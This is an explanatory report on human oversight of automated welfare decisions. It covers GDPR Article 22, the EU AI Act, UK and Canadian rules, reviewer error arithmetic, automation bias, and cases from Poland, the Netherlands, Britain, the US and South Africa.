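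The judgment matters for welfare because many agencies describe their software as decision support. If officials nearly always stop a benefit when the score is above 0.8, the score has in effect decided the case. The court did not say how often officials must follow a score before they count as drawing strongly on it. A rate of 99% would suggest that officials were deferring to the software, but it could also come from careful officials using very good software. An inspector would need to know what officials do with each file, which is another reason to prefer checkable conditions to a percentage.

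A second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), concerned explanations. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Saying how different personal data would have changed the outcome could be enough, but a complicated formula would not. For example, a benefits agency might tell a claimant that the system would not have flagged her if her recorded rent had been £60 lower. She could then check that figure. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

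The right to an explanation belongs mainly to people subject to automated decisions. An agency that adds a meaningful human review may therefore owe the claimant less information about the software, even if the reviewer relied on it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which they are allowed. It would also make clear that a company can call such a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal does not appear to have become law by early October 2026. The EU "omnibus" that took effect in July 2026 changed the AI Act and came from a separate proposal. The rewording would probably affect banks more than benefits agencies, since agencies would still need a law authorizing such decisions with suitable safeguards.

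### The AI Act and the averaging formula

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them (Annex III, point 5(a)). Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the agencies that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties start on 2 December 2027.

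Articles 14 and 26 nearly meet several of the six conditions, but they set no minimum time for a review and do not specifically protect a reviewer who disagrees. An agency could give a well-trained official full authority over 300 files a day and still claim to have complied. Article 86 fills a gap in data protection law by giving people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision with significant adverse effects, even if an official made the decision.

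It is less clear whether point 5(a) covers software that only selects claims for investigation. A government could argue that such a tool does not evaluate eligibility, since an official does that later. A critic could reply that the tool is part of the process for reducing and reclaiming benefits. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but not if they profile people, as fraud models normally do.

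An averaging formula like the one behind Robodebt would almost certainly fall outside the AI Act. The Act applies to systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes those that only execute rules written entirely by people. Dividing a year's income by 26 is such a rule. If an agency used machine learning to choose whose income to average, the Act could cover that choice but not the arithmetic that created the debt.

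Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any automated processing of personal data, so a program that raised debts by averaging people's income, without meaningful review, would need a legal basis and safeguards. It might also count as profiling, because the assumption that people earn at a steady rate is closer to the Dutch regulator's example of a prediction than to its example of a tax rate.

### Britain and Canada

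Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act gives no other criteria for meaningful involvement, but ministers can make regulations on whether particular arrangements qualify.

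The British statute sets the right test, but the outcome matters less than in the EU because an organisation may generally make significant decisions without a human as long as it provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records, which matter for disability benefits. For a decision based only on income, the safeguards can all come after the payment has stopped.

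Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess each system and assign it one of four impact levels, according to how serious its effects would be, how long they would last and whether they could be reversed. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The directive covers technology that assists officials as well as technology that replaces them, and simple rules as well as machine learning. It does not apply to most Canadian social assistance, which is provincial.

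| | Covers a simple formula? | Covers software that only advises? | When a person must be involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | If the decision draws strongly on its output | Before the effects, unless an exception applies |
| EU AI Act | Almost certainly not | Yes, if it is high-risk AI | While the system is in use |
| UK Act of 2025 | Yes | If human involvement is not meaningful | Usually afterwards, on request |
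| Canadian directive | Yes | Yes | Before the decision, at the two higher impact levels |

Canada's approach suits welfare best in one respect, because whether a human must be involved depends on how a mistake would affect the claimant. But requiring a human to make the final decision guarantees only that an official has the authority to decide, and a department could meet that requirement with an official who has no time to read the file.

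### Is selection a decision?

DWP is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose Universal Credit claims for a Targeted Case Review, a check on whether the department is paying the right amount. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes the department as saying that a member of staff will always decide the selected cases. DWP also says that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. It says the review programme as a whole has saved £1.7 billion.

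The department's assurance covers what happens after a claimant is selected for review, but the selection itself may also affect her. The Dutch regulator's advice does not bind British agencies, but it addresses this question in more detail than the other rules and guidance discussed here. Under its broad reading of "decision", the selection counts as one, and the model profiles everyone it scores, including people it does not select. The remaining question is whether selection affects someone significantly.

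In the regulator's view, it normally does not. Somebody who applies for public money can expect an ordinary check, even if it takes time and effort, and has no right to hide her errors. The answer changes if selection automatically triggers something more intrusive, such as an unannounced home visit, if the agency shares the warning with other bodies, or if the same people are selected again and again. The regulator gives the example of chronically ill or disabled taxpayers on low incomes who deduct large care costs. A rule that flags large deductions could select them every year, although each check would be mild.

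For Universal Credit, whether selection for review is a significant decision depends largely on how DWP conducts the review. It probably is not one if DWP keeps paying the claimant, asks for a few documents and closes the matter within a fortnight. But if DWP stops her money because she missed a message about the review, selection has exposed her to a serious risk that other claimants do not face. Even if an official later reads her bank statements conscientiously, that does not help her pay the rent in the meantime.

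The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error, according to IBTimes UK. For every review that finds an error, nearly four find none. The figure is for existing reviews, so it doesn't measure how well the new model works. It suggests that DWP's staff do not treat selection as proof of a mistake, which weakens a SCHUFA-style objection to their final decisions. But it also makes the burden of selection more important, because most people who bear it have done nothing wrong. The Lab says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and non-UK claimants. If the new model did the same, it could significantly affect those groups even if each review ended fairly.

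As the SyRI judgment implied, inspection by an independent body might justify keeping some criteria secret. It is harder to justify refusing to tell a claimant which facts in her own record prompted the review, because she may be the only person who knows that one of them is wrong.

### Child benefit and the travel records

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also pays child benefit, which normally stops if a parent leaves the country for more than eight weeks. In 2025 it used travel records to find parents who seemed to have left and not returned, and suspended their payments. Polish Express, a Polish-language news site, reports, citing the Guardian, that 17,048 of 23,794 parents were entitled to the money and just over 1,100 were not. More than 5,500 cases were still unresolved.

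About 94% of the suspensions in the cases HMRC had resolved were wrong. Even if every unresolved suspension turned out to be justified, 72% of suspensions in the whole group would still have been wrong. One parent had never boarded the plane because their child had an epileptic seizure at check-in. Another had gone abroad to collect a husband's remains, and the records did not show the return journey. In both cases, an official could have learned this from a short conversation with the parent before suspending the benefit.

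A review after suspension could correct the record and restore the payments, and in most of the resolved cases it did. But even if the reviewer had authority, competence, good evidence and plenty of time, the family had already gone without the money, and the parent had to prove that she was living in her own country. Back payments do not refund a late-payment charge, and they do not help a parent who never understood the letter and gave up. The thousands of people with unresolved cases had the least protection, since their payments could remain suspended because nobody had reached a conclusion.

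HMRC would have lost some money if it had kept paying everyone while it made enquiries, but a rough calculation suggests it would have lost less than it withheld from entitled families by stopping payments first. The benefit for one child was £26.05 a week in 2025–26. Suppose every family had one child and each enquiry took eight weeks. Paying the 1,100 or so parents who were not entitled would have cost about £230,000, which HMRC could have tried to recover. Even if all the unresolved cases were also ineligible, the cost would have been about £1.4 million. On the same assumptions, HMRC withheld about £3.6 million from families who were entitled to it.

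## Whether reviewers catch wrong decisions

HMRC's staff restored most of the child benefit payments in the cases they resolved, but only after parents supplied evidence that they were living in Britain. In most oversight schemes, by contrast, a reviewer has to notice the mistake among many correct results before anyone complains.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that people can reliably catch wrong decisions. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals and sorted them by what they ask of humans. Twenty, all passed or proposed legislation, restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Twelve of these let people request human review afterwards. Another 14 documents stress that officials keep their discretion, and ten of those concern American risk scores in criminal justice and child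 protection. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green looked for recent laws and for two especially controversial kinds of tool, so his counts show which approaches governments take but not how common each is worldwide.

He argues that people are bad at the job these policies give them. He also argues that a promise of human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look safe, and shifts the blame for its mistakes from the people who chose it to the staff who operate it.

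### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Reviewers can make decisions worse as well as better. Suppose the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases. Reviewers reverse a share *d* of the wrong results, but they also reverse a share *f* of the correct ones. If every reversal turns a wrong result into a right one or the other way round, the share of wrong decisions after review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

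The first term of the sum covers the mistakes reviewers miss, and the second covers the correct results they wrongly change. The table applies the formula to 1,000 results, with *d* fixed at 50%, meaning reviewers catch half of the software's mistakes.

| | Wrong before review | Mistakes caught | Correct results spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 10%, *f* = 6% | 100 | 50 | 54 | 104 |
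| *e* = 10%, *f* = 2% | 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| *e* = 2%, *f* = 2% | 20 | 10 | about 20 | about 30 |

In the top row, the reviewers catch half the mistakes but spoil 6% of the correct results, so the error rate rises from 10% to 10.4%. If they spoil only 2% of the correct results, the error rate falls to 6.8%. In the bottom row, these more careful reviewers check better software and raise its error rate from 2% to about 3%, because there are few mistakes to find and many correct results to spoil.

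Review lowers the number of errors only if *f* is smaller than *d* × *e*/(1 − *e*). That limit is about 5.6% in the top two rows and about 1% in the bottom one. Frequent disagreement with the software is not reliable evidence of good oversight, since the reviewers in the top row reverse more results than those in the middle row but leave more errors.

When software is very bad, almost any reviewer can improve on its decisions, so improvement alone doesn't show that oversight is successful. About 94% of HMRC's resolved suspensions were wrong, and deciding those cases by coin toss would have cut the error rate to about 50%. Green argues that if officials trust an algorithm only on condition that people often overrule it, they should improve it or stop using it.

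Like the accuracy figures for thresholds A and B, the formula counts all errors equally. If the 1,000 results are recommendations to stop a benefit, the reviewers in the top row save 50 people from a wrongful suspension and let 54 people keep money they are not owed. Errors rise by four, but many people would still prefer this outcome, because a wrongful suspension can lead to an eviction that does a family lasting harm, while the agency can try to recover an overpayment. If the results are recommendations to award a benefit, the same reviewers prevent 50 incorrect awards and turn away 54 people who qualify, which far fewer people would welcome.

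### Automation bias

Green's case that people review badly draws on several decades of research, much of it from outside welfare. Psychologists first studied automation bias in fields such as aviation and medicine. They distinguish errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which someone follows the system although other evidence contradicts it. A benefits official makes an error of omission if she misses an underpayment because the software did not flag it, and an error of commission if she stops a benefit because of an alert that the payslips in the file show to be false. Training helps somewhat, but in the research Green cites, the bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to check.

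His examples from policing and the courts show different problems. London officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they really were, so their *d* in the formula was too low. The problem with American judges looks more like a high *f*, because they often overrule pretrial risk scores. They frequently detain defendants whom the tool recommends releasing, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

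Explanations do not seem to fix reviewers' failure to catch wrong decisions. Green reports experiments in which an explanation led people to trust a recommendation more, even when it was wrong, and one in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its errors. These findings are a problem for laws that rely on transparency to produce better reviewers. They do much less to weaken the case for giving explanations to claimants, who know facts about their own lives that an official does not.

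Green also draws on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation". An agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own. The argument is strong when the official and the software use the same data. But a caseworker who predicts less accurately than the software can still correct it if she has time to find out facts missing from its data, for example by phoning a family and learning that they never boarded their flight.

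### Experiments on public decisions

In experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people who make public decisions follow advice more when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a human expert. Participants received equivalent recommendations from one or the other, along with evidence that contradicted them. The two groups did not differ significantly in how far they followed the advice.

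This is good evidence that people don't defer more to a computer than to a consultant, at least in a single encounter. It is only mildly reassuring about oversight, because people who defer equally to both will still approve the computer's mistakes. The researchers also warn that automation bias could grow as officials get used to working with an algorithm every day, which a survey experiment cannot reproduce.

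They were also concerned about what they call selective adherence, people's tendency to follow advice when it fits what they already believe, including stereotypes about a group. Suppose an algorithm wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups. If officials clear 80 in the group they regard as honest and 20 in the group they distrust, they catch half of the mistakes overall, as in the table, but a wrongly flagged person in the distrusted group is four times as likely to remain under suspicion. An agency that measured only the average would miss this difference. The evidence for selective adherence is mixed. The pattern did not appear in an experiment that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran with civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, perhaps because the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

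Averages can also mislead in trials of language-model assistants. Caseworkers were more accurate with Nava's chatbot, which is a good reason to use such a tool but does not show that they notice when it is wrong. Suppose caseworkers answer 60 of 100 questions correctly by themselves, and an assistant answers 85 correctly. If they copy all its answers, their score rises to 85, but they catch none of its 15 mistakes. They may even get some of those 15 questions wrong that they would have got right by themselves. To assess oversight, a trial has to measure caseworkers' accuracy separately on the questions the assistant gets wrong.

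### Poland's job centres

In Poland, officials doing their ordinary work could overrule an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into profiles. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the software used 24 items of information about each person and gave each answer between 0 and 8 points, with more points meaning that the person was less employable. People with more than 22 points went into the second profile, which gave access to the widest range of help. Those with more than 59 went into the third, which in practice excluded them from most programmes.

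Some of the points are hard to defend. People who said they had registered mainly to get health insurance received four, and every woman received one for being a woman. A woman who gave the same answers as a man with 59 points therefore had 60, which put her in the third profile while he stayed in the second.

Being wrongly placed in either the second or the third profile could hurt someone. People in the third profile lost the chance of training, but they kept free health insurance without having to look for work. A seriously ill unemployed person might therefore have been worse off in the second profile, where she could be penalised for failing to cooperate.

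Polish job centre counsellors hardly ever changed the profile that the software proposed. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports ministry data from 2015 showing changes in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had made a change at least once. *Poland*, an article by the German watchdog AlgorithmWatch, cites early statistics that put the figure at just under 1%. In later work, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska put it below 4%.

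These figures limit how many mistakes the counsellors can have caught. If 10% of the profiles were wrong and every change was an improvement, counsellors who changed 0.58% of profiles corrected fewer than six in every hundred mistakes. If they changed 4% of profiles, they corrected at most 40 in every hundred. The share of wrong profiles is unknown, and it is unclear what a correct profile would have been, because the ministry had adjusted the scoring to place fixed proportions of the unemployed in each profile, at first 20%, 60% and 20%, and had not based the categories on an analysis of what people needed.

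Automation bias probably does not explain the low figure, because staff do not seem to have thought highly of the system. In the government's own evaluation, according to AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. A tool can be useless without being wrong, but staff who trusted the system's judgement over their own would be unlikely to answer this way.

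Sztandar-Sztanderska's *How Context Matters* (2025) looks beyond the psychology of the individual reviewer. It uses several research methods to study the Polish system and identifies four groups of factors that shaped what counsellors could do: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. According to ITA's *Human in the Loop* (2025), a notice for a seminar she gave at an Austrian research institute, staff relied too heavily on the algorithm's advice, and these factors limited their ability to oversee it. Other research on the same job centres suggests what each group of factors might include.

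The ministry wanted uniform assessments across the country, but it also told counsellors that they had the final say. Its training manual said they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and "his answers". On that reading, overrides were meant to guard against dishonest jobseekers as much as to correct the software's mistakes.

The way the offices were organised left counsellors almost no time to reconsider a decision. In 2014 the offices averaged 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per required question. Staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change, and some managers forbade changes altogether.

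Niklas found in *Profiling the unemployed* that clerks understood their task in quite different ways. Many treated the computer as the decision-maker. Others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person hoped for.

The technology also discouraged counsellors from changing profiles. A counsellor who wanted to change one had to type a justification while the screen displayed a warning that the system recorded all changes. If the justification took five minutes to write, she could have interviewed another person in the same time.

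However, the counsellors influenced the results more than the number of overrides shows. They asked open questions and then ticked whichever fixed answer seemed closest. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that one counsellor entered "too much competition" for a homeless person if the problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and poor job-seeking skills if it seemed to be hygiene. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score.

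This was human judgement, but it had few of the benefits people expect from oversight. The jobseeker could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, and had no right of appeal against the profile. A counsellor could help someone out of generosity or harm them out of prejudice, and neither would appear in the statistics on overrides. The counsellor's choices became part of the data, so anyone who later compared the profile with the recorded answers would have found nothing wrong.

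### Child protection workers and risk scores

Child protection staff in Douglas County, Colorado, behaved very differently. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers using risk scores to discuss whether the authorities should intervene in a family. The workers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they seldom moved closer to it. They said the algorithm gave too much weight to past records and particular risk factors, and lacked information about the context.

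In the transcripts, the workers did not object to the tool in principle, and they used its score when they found it informative. This is close to what laws on meaningful oversight require, but it does not show that the workers were right. A worker who disregards a score of 10 out of 20 may be using better information about the family, or may be ignoring a useful warning. We cannot tell which from what she says in a meeting, because people can usually find a reason for the view they already hold.

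A study from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, bears more directly on mistakes. The county's tool estimates the likelihood that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, and staff use the estimate when deciding which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues evaluated the tool in 2020 and found, as Green acknowledges, that staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors. This is important evidence that people do not always defer to a computer, and it supports a high *d*. Whether review improved decisions overall also depends on *f*, the share of sound estimates that staff rejected.

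Both counties were making decisions about child protection, and a reviewer who performs well there might not do so in a benefits office. Colleagues tend to discuss a case of possible abuse, which they rarely do with a housing benefit claim, and everyone involved knows how serious a mistake would be.

### Why the results differ

Workload is the most obvious difference. A Polish counsellor had about five minutes to ask the questions, enter the answers and consider the result. That is probably too little time to form an independent opinion of a stranger's prospects. Nevada's plan for AI-drafted rulings on unemployment benefits would put referees under similar time pressure.

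How difficult it is to disagree also matters, but paperwork alone does not explain the Polish figures. Allegheny County has also required staff to justify overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval, and its staff still corrected many errors. A written justification may be tolerable for someone with time to write it and a supervisor willing to be persuaded, but for a counsellor with a queue outside and a manager who dislikes changes, the same requirement almost amounts to a prohibition. *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) adds a reviewer's legal liability to the things an agency has to settle, along with her time, her data and the options open to her.

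The reviewers also differed in what they knew. Douglas County's workers thought the score left out context that they had. The Polish software worked largely from answers the counsellor had just typed in, so she often had little other information to check its result against. If she did know something relevant, she could sometimes get the profile she wanted by ticking a different box, which was quicker than an override and triggered no warning.

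Whether officials override the computer may also depend on what happens if they do nothing. In Poland, the computer's profile stood unless a counsellor changed it. In Douglas County, caseworkers reached their own view and could keep it when the score disagreed. If people tend to stick with the default, that tendency would lead the Polish counsellors to accept the computer's profile and the Douglas County caseworkers to keep their own judgment.

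Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in experiments that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human after seeing either make a mistake. The experiments did not involve welfare staff, but caseworkers who have seen a tool wrongly score a family they know may similarly discount its later scores, even correct ones.

These explanations are plausible, but Polish job centres and American child protection offices differ in dozens of ways, so comparing a few such agencies cannot show how much each explanation contributes. An agency could learn more by varying one condition at a time, for instance by giving a random half of its reviewers 20 minutes for each file and the other half five. If it used test files like those the Dutch regulator proposed, it would have to count the correct results that reviewers overturned as well as the wrong ones they caught.

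The same regulator's suggestion that reviewers decide before they see the algorithm's answer looks promising. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm this way. Reviewers then have a view of their own to defend, much as the caseworkers in Douglas County did. But deciding first takes more staff time than approving a result on a screen, so it reduces the savings that led the agency to automate.

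### Cover for bad systems

Green also objects that oversight shields bad systems from criticism. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of its algorithm for assessing jobseekers. When critics raised concerns, the service called the algorithm only a "second opinion" that a human had to review. Green thinks this lets an agency take credit for the algorithm when things go well and blame the human when they go badly.

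He finds the same confusion in *State v. Loomis*, a criminal case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score that never changes a sentence is pointless, and if it does change some sentences, the court has to ask whether it is good enough to do so. A benefits agency is similarly inconsistent if it tells the treasury that its software saves millions but tells claimants that the software doesn't affect officials' decisions.

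It is harder to establish whether human oversight reduces scrutiny. Green's examples show what agencies and courts said, but not how the public or parliament would have reacted if no human had been involved. Poland is a partial counterexample, because counsellors there had the final say, yet auditors, the human rights commissioner and the constitutional court still criticised the profiling system, and the government abolished it.

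### Who takes the blame

Blame can shift to reviewers whether or not they are good at their job. Green's main example comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the detective and a commanding officer were disciplined, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated properly, but the chief had given him an unreliable tool.

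Welfare agencies can divide responsibility in the same way. Suppose a Polish counsellor accepted a third profile for the woman with 60 points, who then lost her chance of a training course. The counsellor formally made the decision, but ministry officials chose to add a point for being a woman, set the boundary at 59 and introduced the interviews without hiring enough people to conduct them. Disciplining the counsellor would have left the same scoring rules and staff shortage in place for others.

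This does not excuse officials who could have done better. Members of the Dutch anti-fraud team who stopped families' childcare benefits without establishing wrongdoing in each case had choices, and a caseworker is responsible for ignoring a payslip she had time to read. People should be held responsible for what they could control, which for an agency's leaders includes the workload. Green therefore wants agencies, before they use an algorithm, to justify it and produce evidence that their reviewers can oversee it.

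## Public and institutional control of welfare algorithms

In the first stage of Green's proposal, an agency must justify its algorithm and show that its oversight works. In the second, the public reviews the agency's case, and the agency may start using the algorithm only if the public approves. Green would thus rely less on individual officials to oversee algorithms and more on the institutions above them.

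Under the first stage, Poland's labour ministry would have had to show in advance that counsellors could correct wrong profiles in a five-minute interview, perhaps by giving some of them test files with known errors. If they had missed most of the errors, the ministry could have allowed more time, dropped the system or argued that the scoring was good enough without counsellors' corrections. Telling counsellors that they had the final say would not have been enough. Green's proposal reverses the burden of proof, because at present claimants and their lawyers usually have to prove harm after it has happened.

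The second stage is needed because no trial can settle a value choice like the one between thresholds A and B. The decision then depends heavily on who acts for the public, since parliament and a panel of claimants could easily choose differently.

### What each control can stop

Governments already have several ways to control a system, and they take effect at different points in its life.

| Control | What it can stop | What it can miss |
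|---|---|---|
| Legislation | A type of system, or its use for certain decisions | A harsh rule that legislators wanted |
| Impact assessment | A project with foreseeable harms, before it starts | Harms that nobody foresaw or that the agency played down |
| Public register | Secret use of a system | Faults in a system whose entry is incomplete or out of date |
| Independent audit | Errors and bias that the agency overlooked or hid | Faults that develop after the audit |
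| Testing before launch | Faults that appear in past or invented cases | Faults that appear only with real applicants |
| Monitoring of successful appeals | A mistake that keeps recurring | Mistakes that people do not appeal against |
| Power to suspend | Further harm from a known fault | Harm already done |

These controls depend on one another. The tribunal that ruled against Robodebt's income averaging, for example, had no power to suspend the scheme.

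Appeal figures can understate an agency's error rate when wrongly refused claimants don't appeal. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. If 100 of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and 80 win, only 0.8% of refusals are reversed, although the true error rate is 10%. The agency would have to recheck a random sample of refusals to estimate the true rate. Appeals are more useful for identifying the type of mistake. If 60 of the 80 successful appeals involve the same misread field, the agency knows what to fix and which other files to reopen.

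### Claimants and watchdogs

Two American advocacy groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, published a more detailed design for benefits agencies. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) advise agencies to consider first whether an algorithm suits the task, and not to use one if it does not. If an agency goes ahead, whoever oversees the system needs real power to monitor, change, suspend or stop using it. Current benefit recipients should have meaningful input throughout, starting with the decision to adopt the system. Early input is important because once an agency has signed the contract, claimants may still be able to improve details such as the wording of a letter, but they can hardly challenge the purchase.

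Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that existing research has not established which oversight techniques work in benefits agencies. They recommend that agencies monitor whatever arrangement they choose. Green's test is stricter because an agency without evidence would have to run its own trial before launch.

AUTO-WELF, a research project on welfare automation in eight European countries, found that developers rarely involve caseworkers or claimants directly. The project's *Getting people involved in welfare automation* recommends that European institutions oblige public administrations to include both groups in design. It also proposes an algorithm ombudsman in each member state and a European register that agencies would have to keep up to date. The register would cover tools that only support officials and simple systems outside the AI Act, so an averaging formula like Robodebt's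 would have to be listed.

The Netherlands already has a public algorithm register and has made its data protection authority the country's algorithm watchdog. Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, found that the authority had no formal powers in this new coordinating role when they studied it, and had to rely on informal relationships and the powers of other supervisors. The authority can fine an agency for breaking data protection law, as it did after the childcare benefits scandal, but a welfare algorithm can be harmful without breaking that law. Segeren's contact address is at the authority, so this criticism comes partly from inside it.

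### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam used many of these controls on Smart Check, a model that helped staff decide which social assistance applications to investigate before paying. The city described the model in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the national Algorithm Register. The model used 15 pieces of data, including information about an applicant's housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. If it labelled an application as worth investigating, one enforcement officer checked whether that was right, a second investigated, and an official from another department made the decision. The city also assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights, and trained staff to resist automation bias.

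The model gave biased results in testing, so the city revised it. The city then reported in the register that its model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and chose applications for investigation better than staff did. The city tried the model on real applications from April to July 2023.

The pilot did not fulfil these hopes. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025, after a public records request gave them several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants. According to their account on the Pulitzer Center's website, the city found that the system was still not fair and effective. The council representing benefit recipients had objected to Smart Check, but according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the investigation, the city scrapped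 the model because some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women.

The data listed in the register do not include an applicant's sex, but a model can still be biased against women if the facts it does use, such as housing, differ on average between women and men. A test on past cases may not reveal this bias if later applicants are different. The model had also learned from past applications that staff had thought worth investigating, so it could have picked up some of their habits.

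A small pilot can also miss bias. Suppose 100 women and 100 men submit correct applications, and the model flags 12 of the women and 8 of the men. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about a third of the time even if the model treated both groups alike. With 10,000 people in each group, the same percentages would be very strong evidence of bias. To detect small differences, a city therefore has to test the model on more people, some of whom will be harmed if it is biased.

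Amsterdam's experience is good evidence for testing a system on real cases and being willing to stop it. Its experience with registers is less encouraging. The city last changed its entry for Smart Check in September 2025, two years after it stopped using the model. The entry lists the model as out of use, but still describes its expected advantages and gives no pilot results. A resident who relied on the entry might conclude that the city had abandoned a model that was fairer than its staff.

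Stopping the model also left those staff to choose whom to investigate. The city's own tests had suggested that existing practice was less equal on most characteristics, so the city had good reason to measure staff decisions in the same way.

### South Africa's distress grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for unemployed working-age adults, and it now pays R370 a month, about $23. The country's social security agency, SASSA, checks applicants against government databases, including tax and unemployment insurance records. Rules that took effect in April 2022 restricted applications to an online form and required a check of the applicant's bank account. The bank check prevailed if it conflicted with the databases. The income limit has been R624 a month since August 2022.

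Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 from her brother to buy medicine for their mother. The bank check shows that she received more than R624, but not what the money was for, so SASSA rejects her application. She can appeal to a tribunal, but these rules bar evidence that was missing from her application, including her brother's message explaining the payment. Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Grant Declined?* reports that applicants must appeal separately for each month they are refused, and that a decision can take 60 to 90 days.

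The database checks also produced serious errors. allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa* reports that 2.1 million people failed the first checks in 2020 because their names were on the unemployment insurance database. SASSA later said that up to 85% of those rejections, or almost 1.8 million, may have been wrong.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in court. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports their claim that the tribunal rejected 99% of appeals. The tribunal had to work from much the same information as the software, so it could seldom have discovered that a deposit was a loan or money for somebody else. The high rejection rate therefore does not necessarily show that the original decisions were sound.

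The government had a reasonable defence of checking incomes. The National Treasury told the court that bank records were the most reliable evidence available, that the checks prevented fraud and waste, and that a wider appeal process could correct wrongful exclusions. In his judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) agreed that a government needs safeguards when paying out public money, but said they must be reasonable and fair and must not deliberately exclude people who qualify. The government conceded that the ban on new evidence made appeals too narrow.

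Twala held in January 2025 that the online-only rule was unconstitutional and that SASSA had acted unlawfully by failing to pay people it had approved. He also declared the rules authorising the automated bank and database checks invalid, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). According to *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fasken, the judgment requires the government to let people present new evidence on appeal. The judgment also ordered the government to raise the grant and the income limit progressively.

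Some accounts go further than the judgment. Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) presents a passage about officials using procedural barriers to stay within budget as a finding, but in the judgment that passage is part of Twala's summary of the applicants' case. The newspaper also quotes him as saying that the online application had an "ulterior purpose" and reduced the number of recipients, so he seems to have accepted part of their argument.

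The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that judges at the hearing questioned whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones or internet access. The government said that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports that the social development department later told parliament it could not finalise its plans for a permanent income support scheme until the court ruled.

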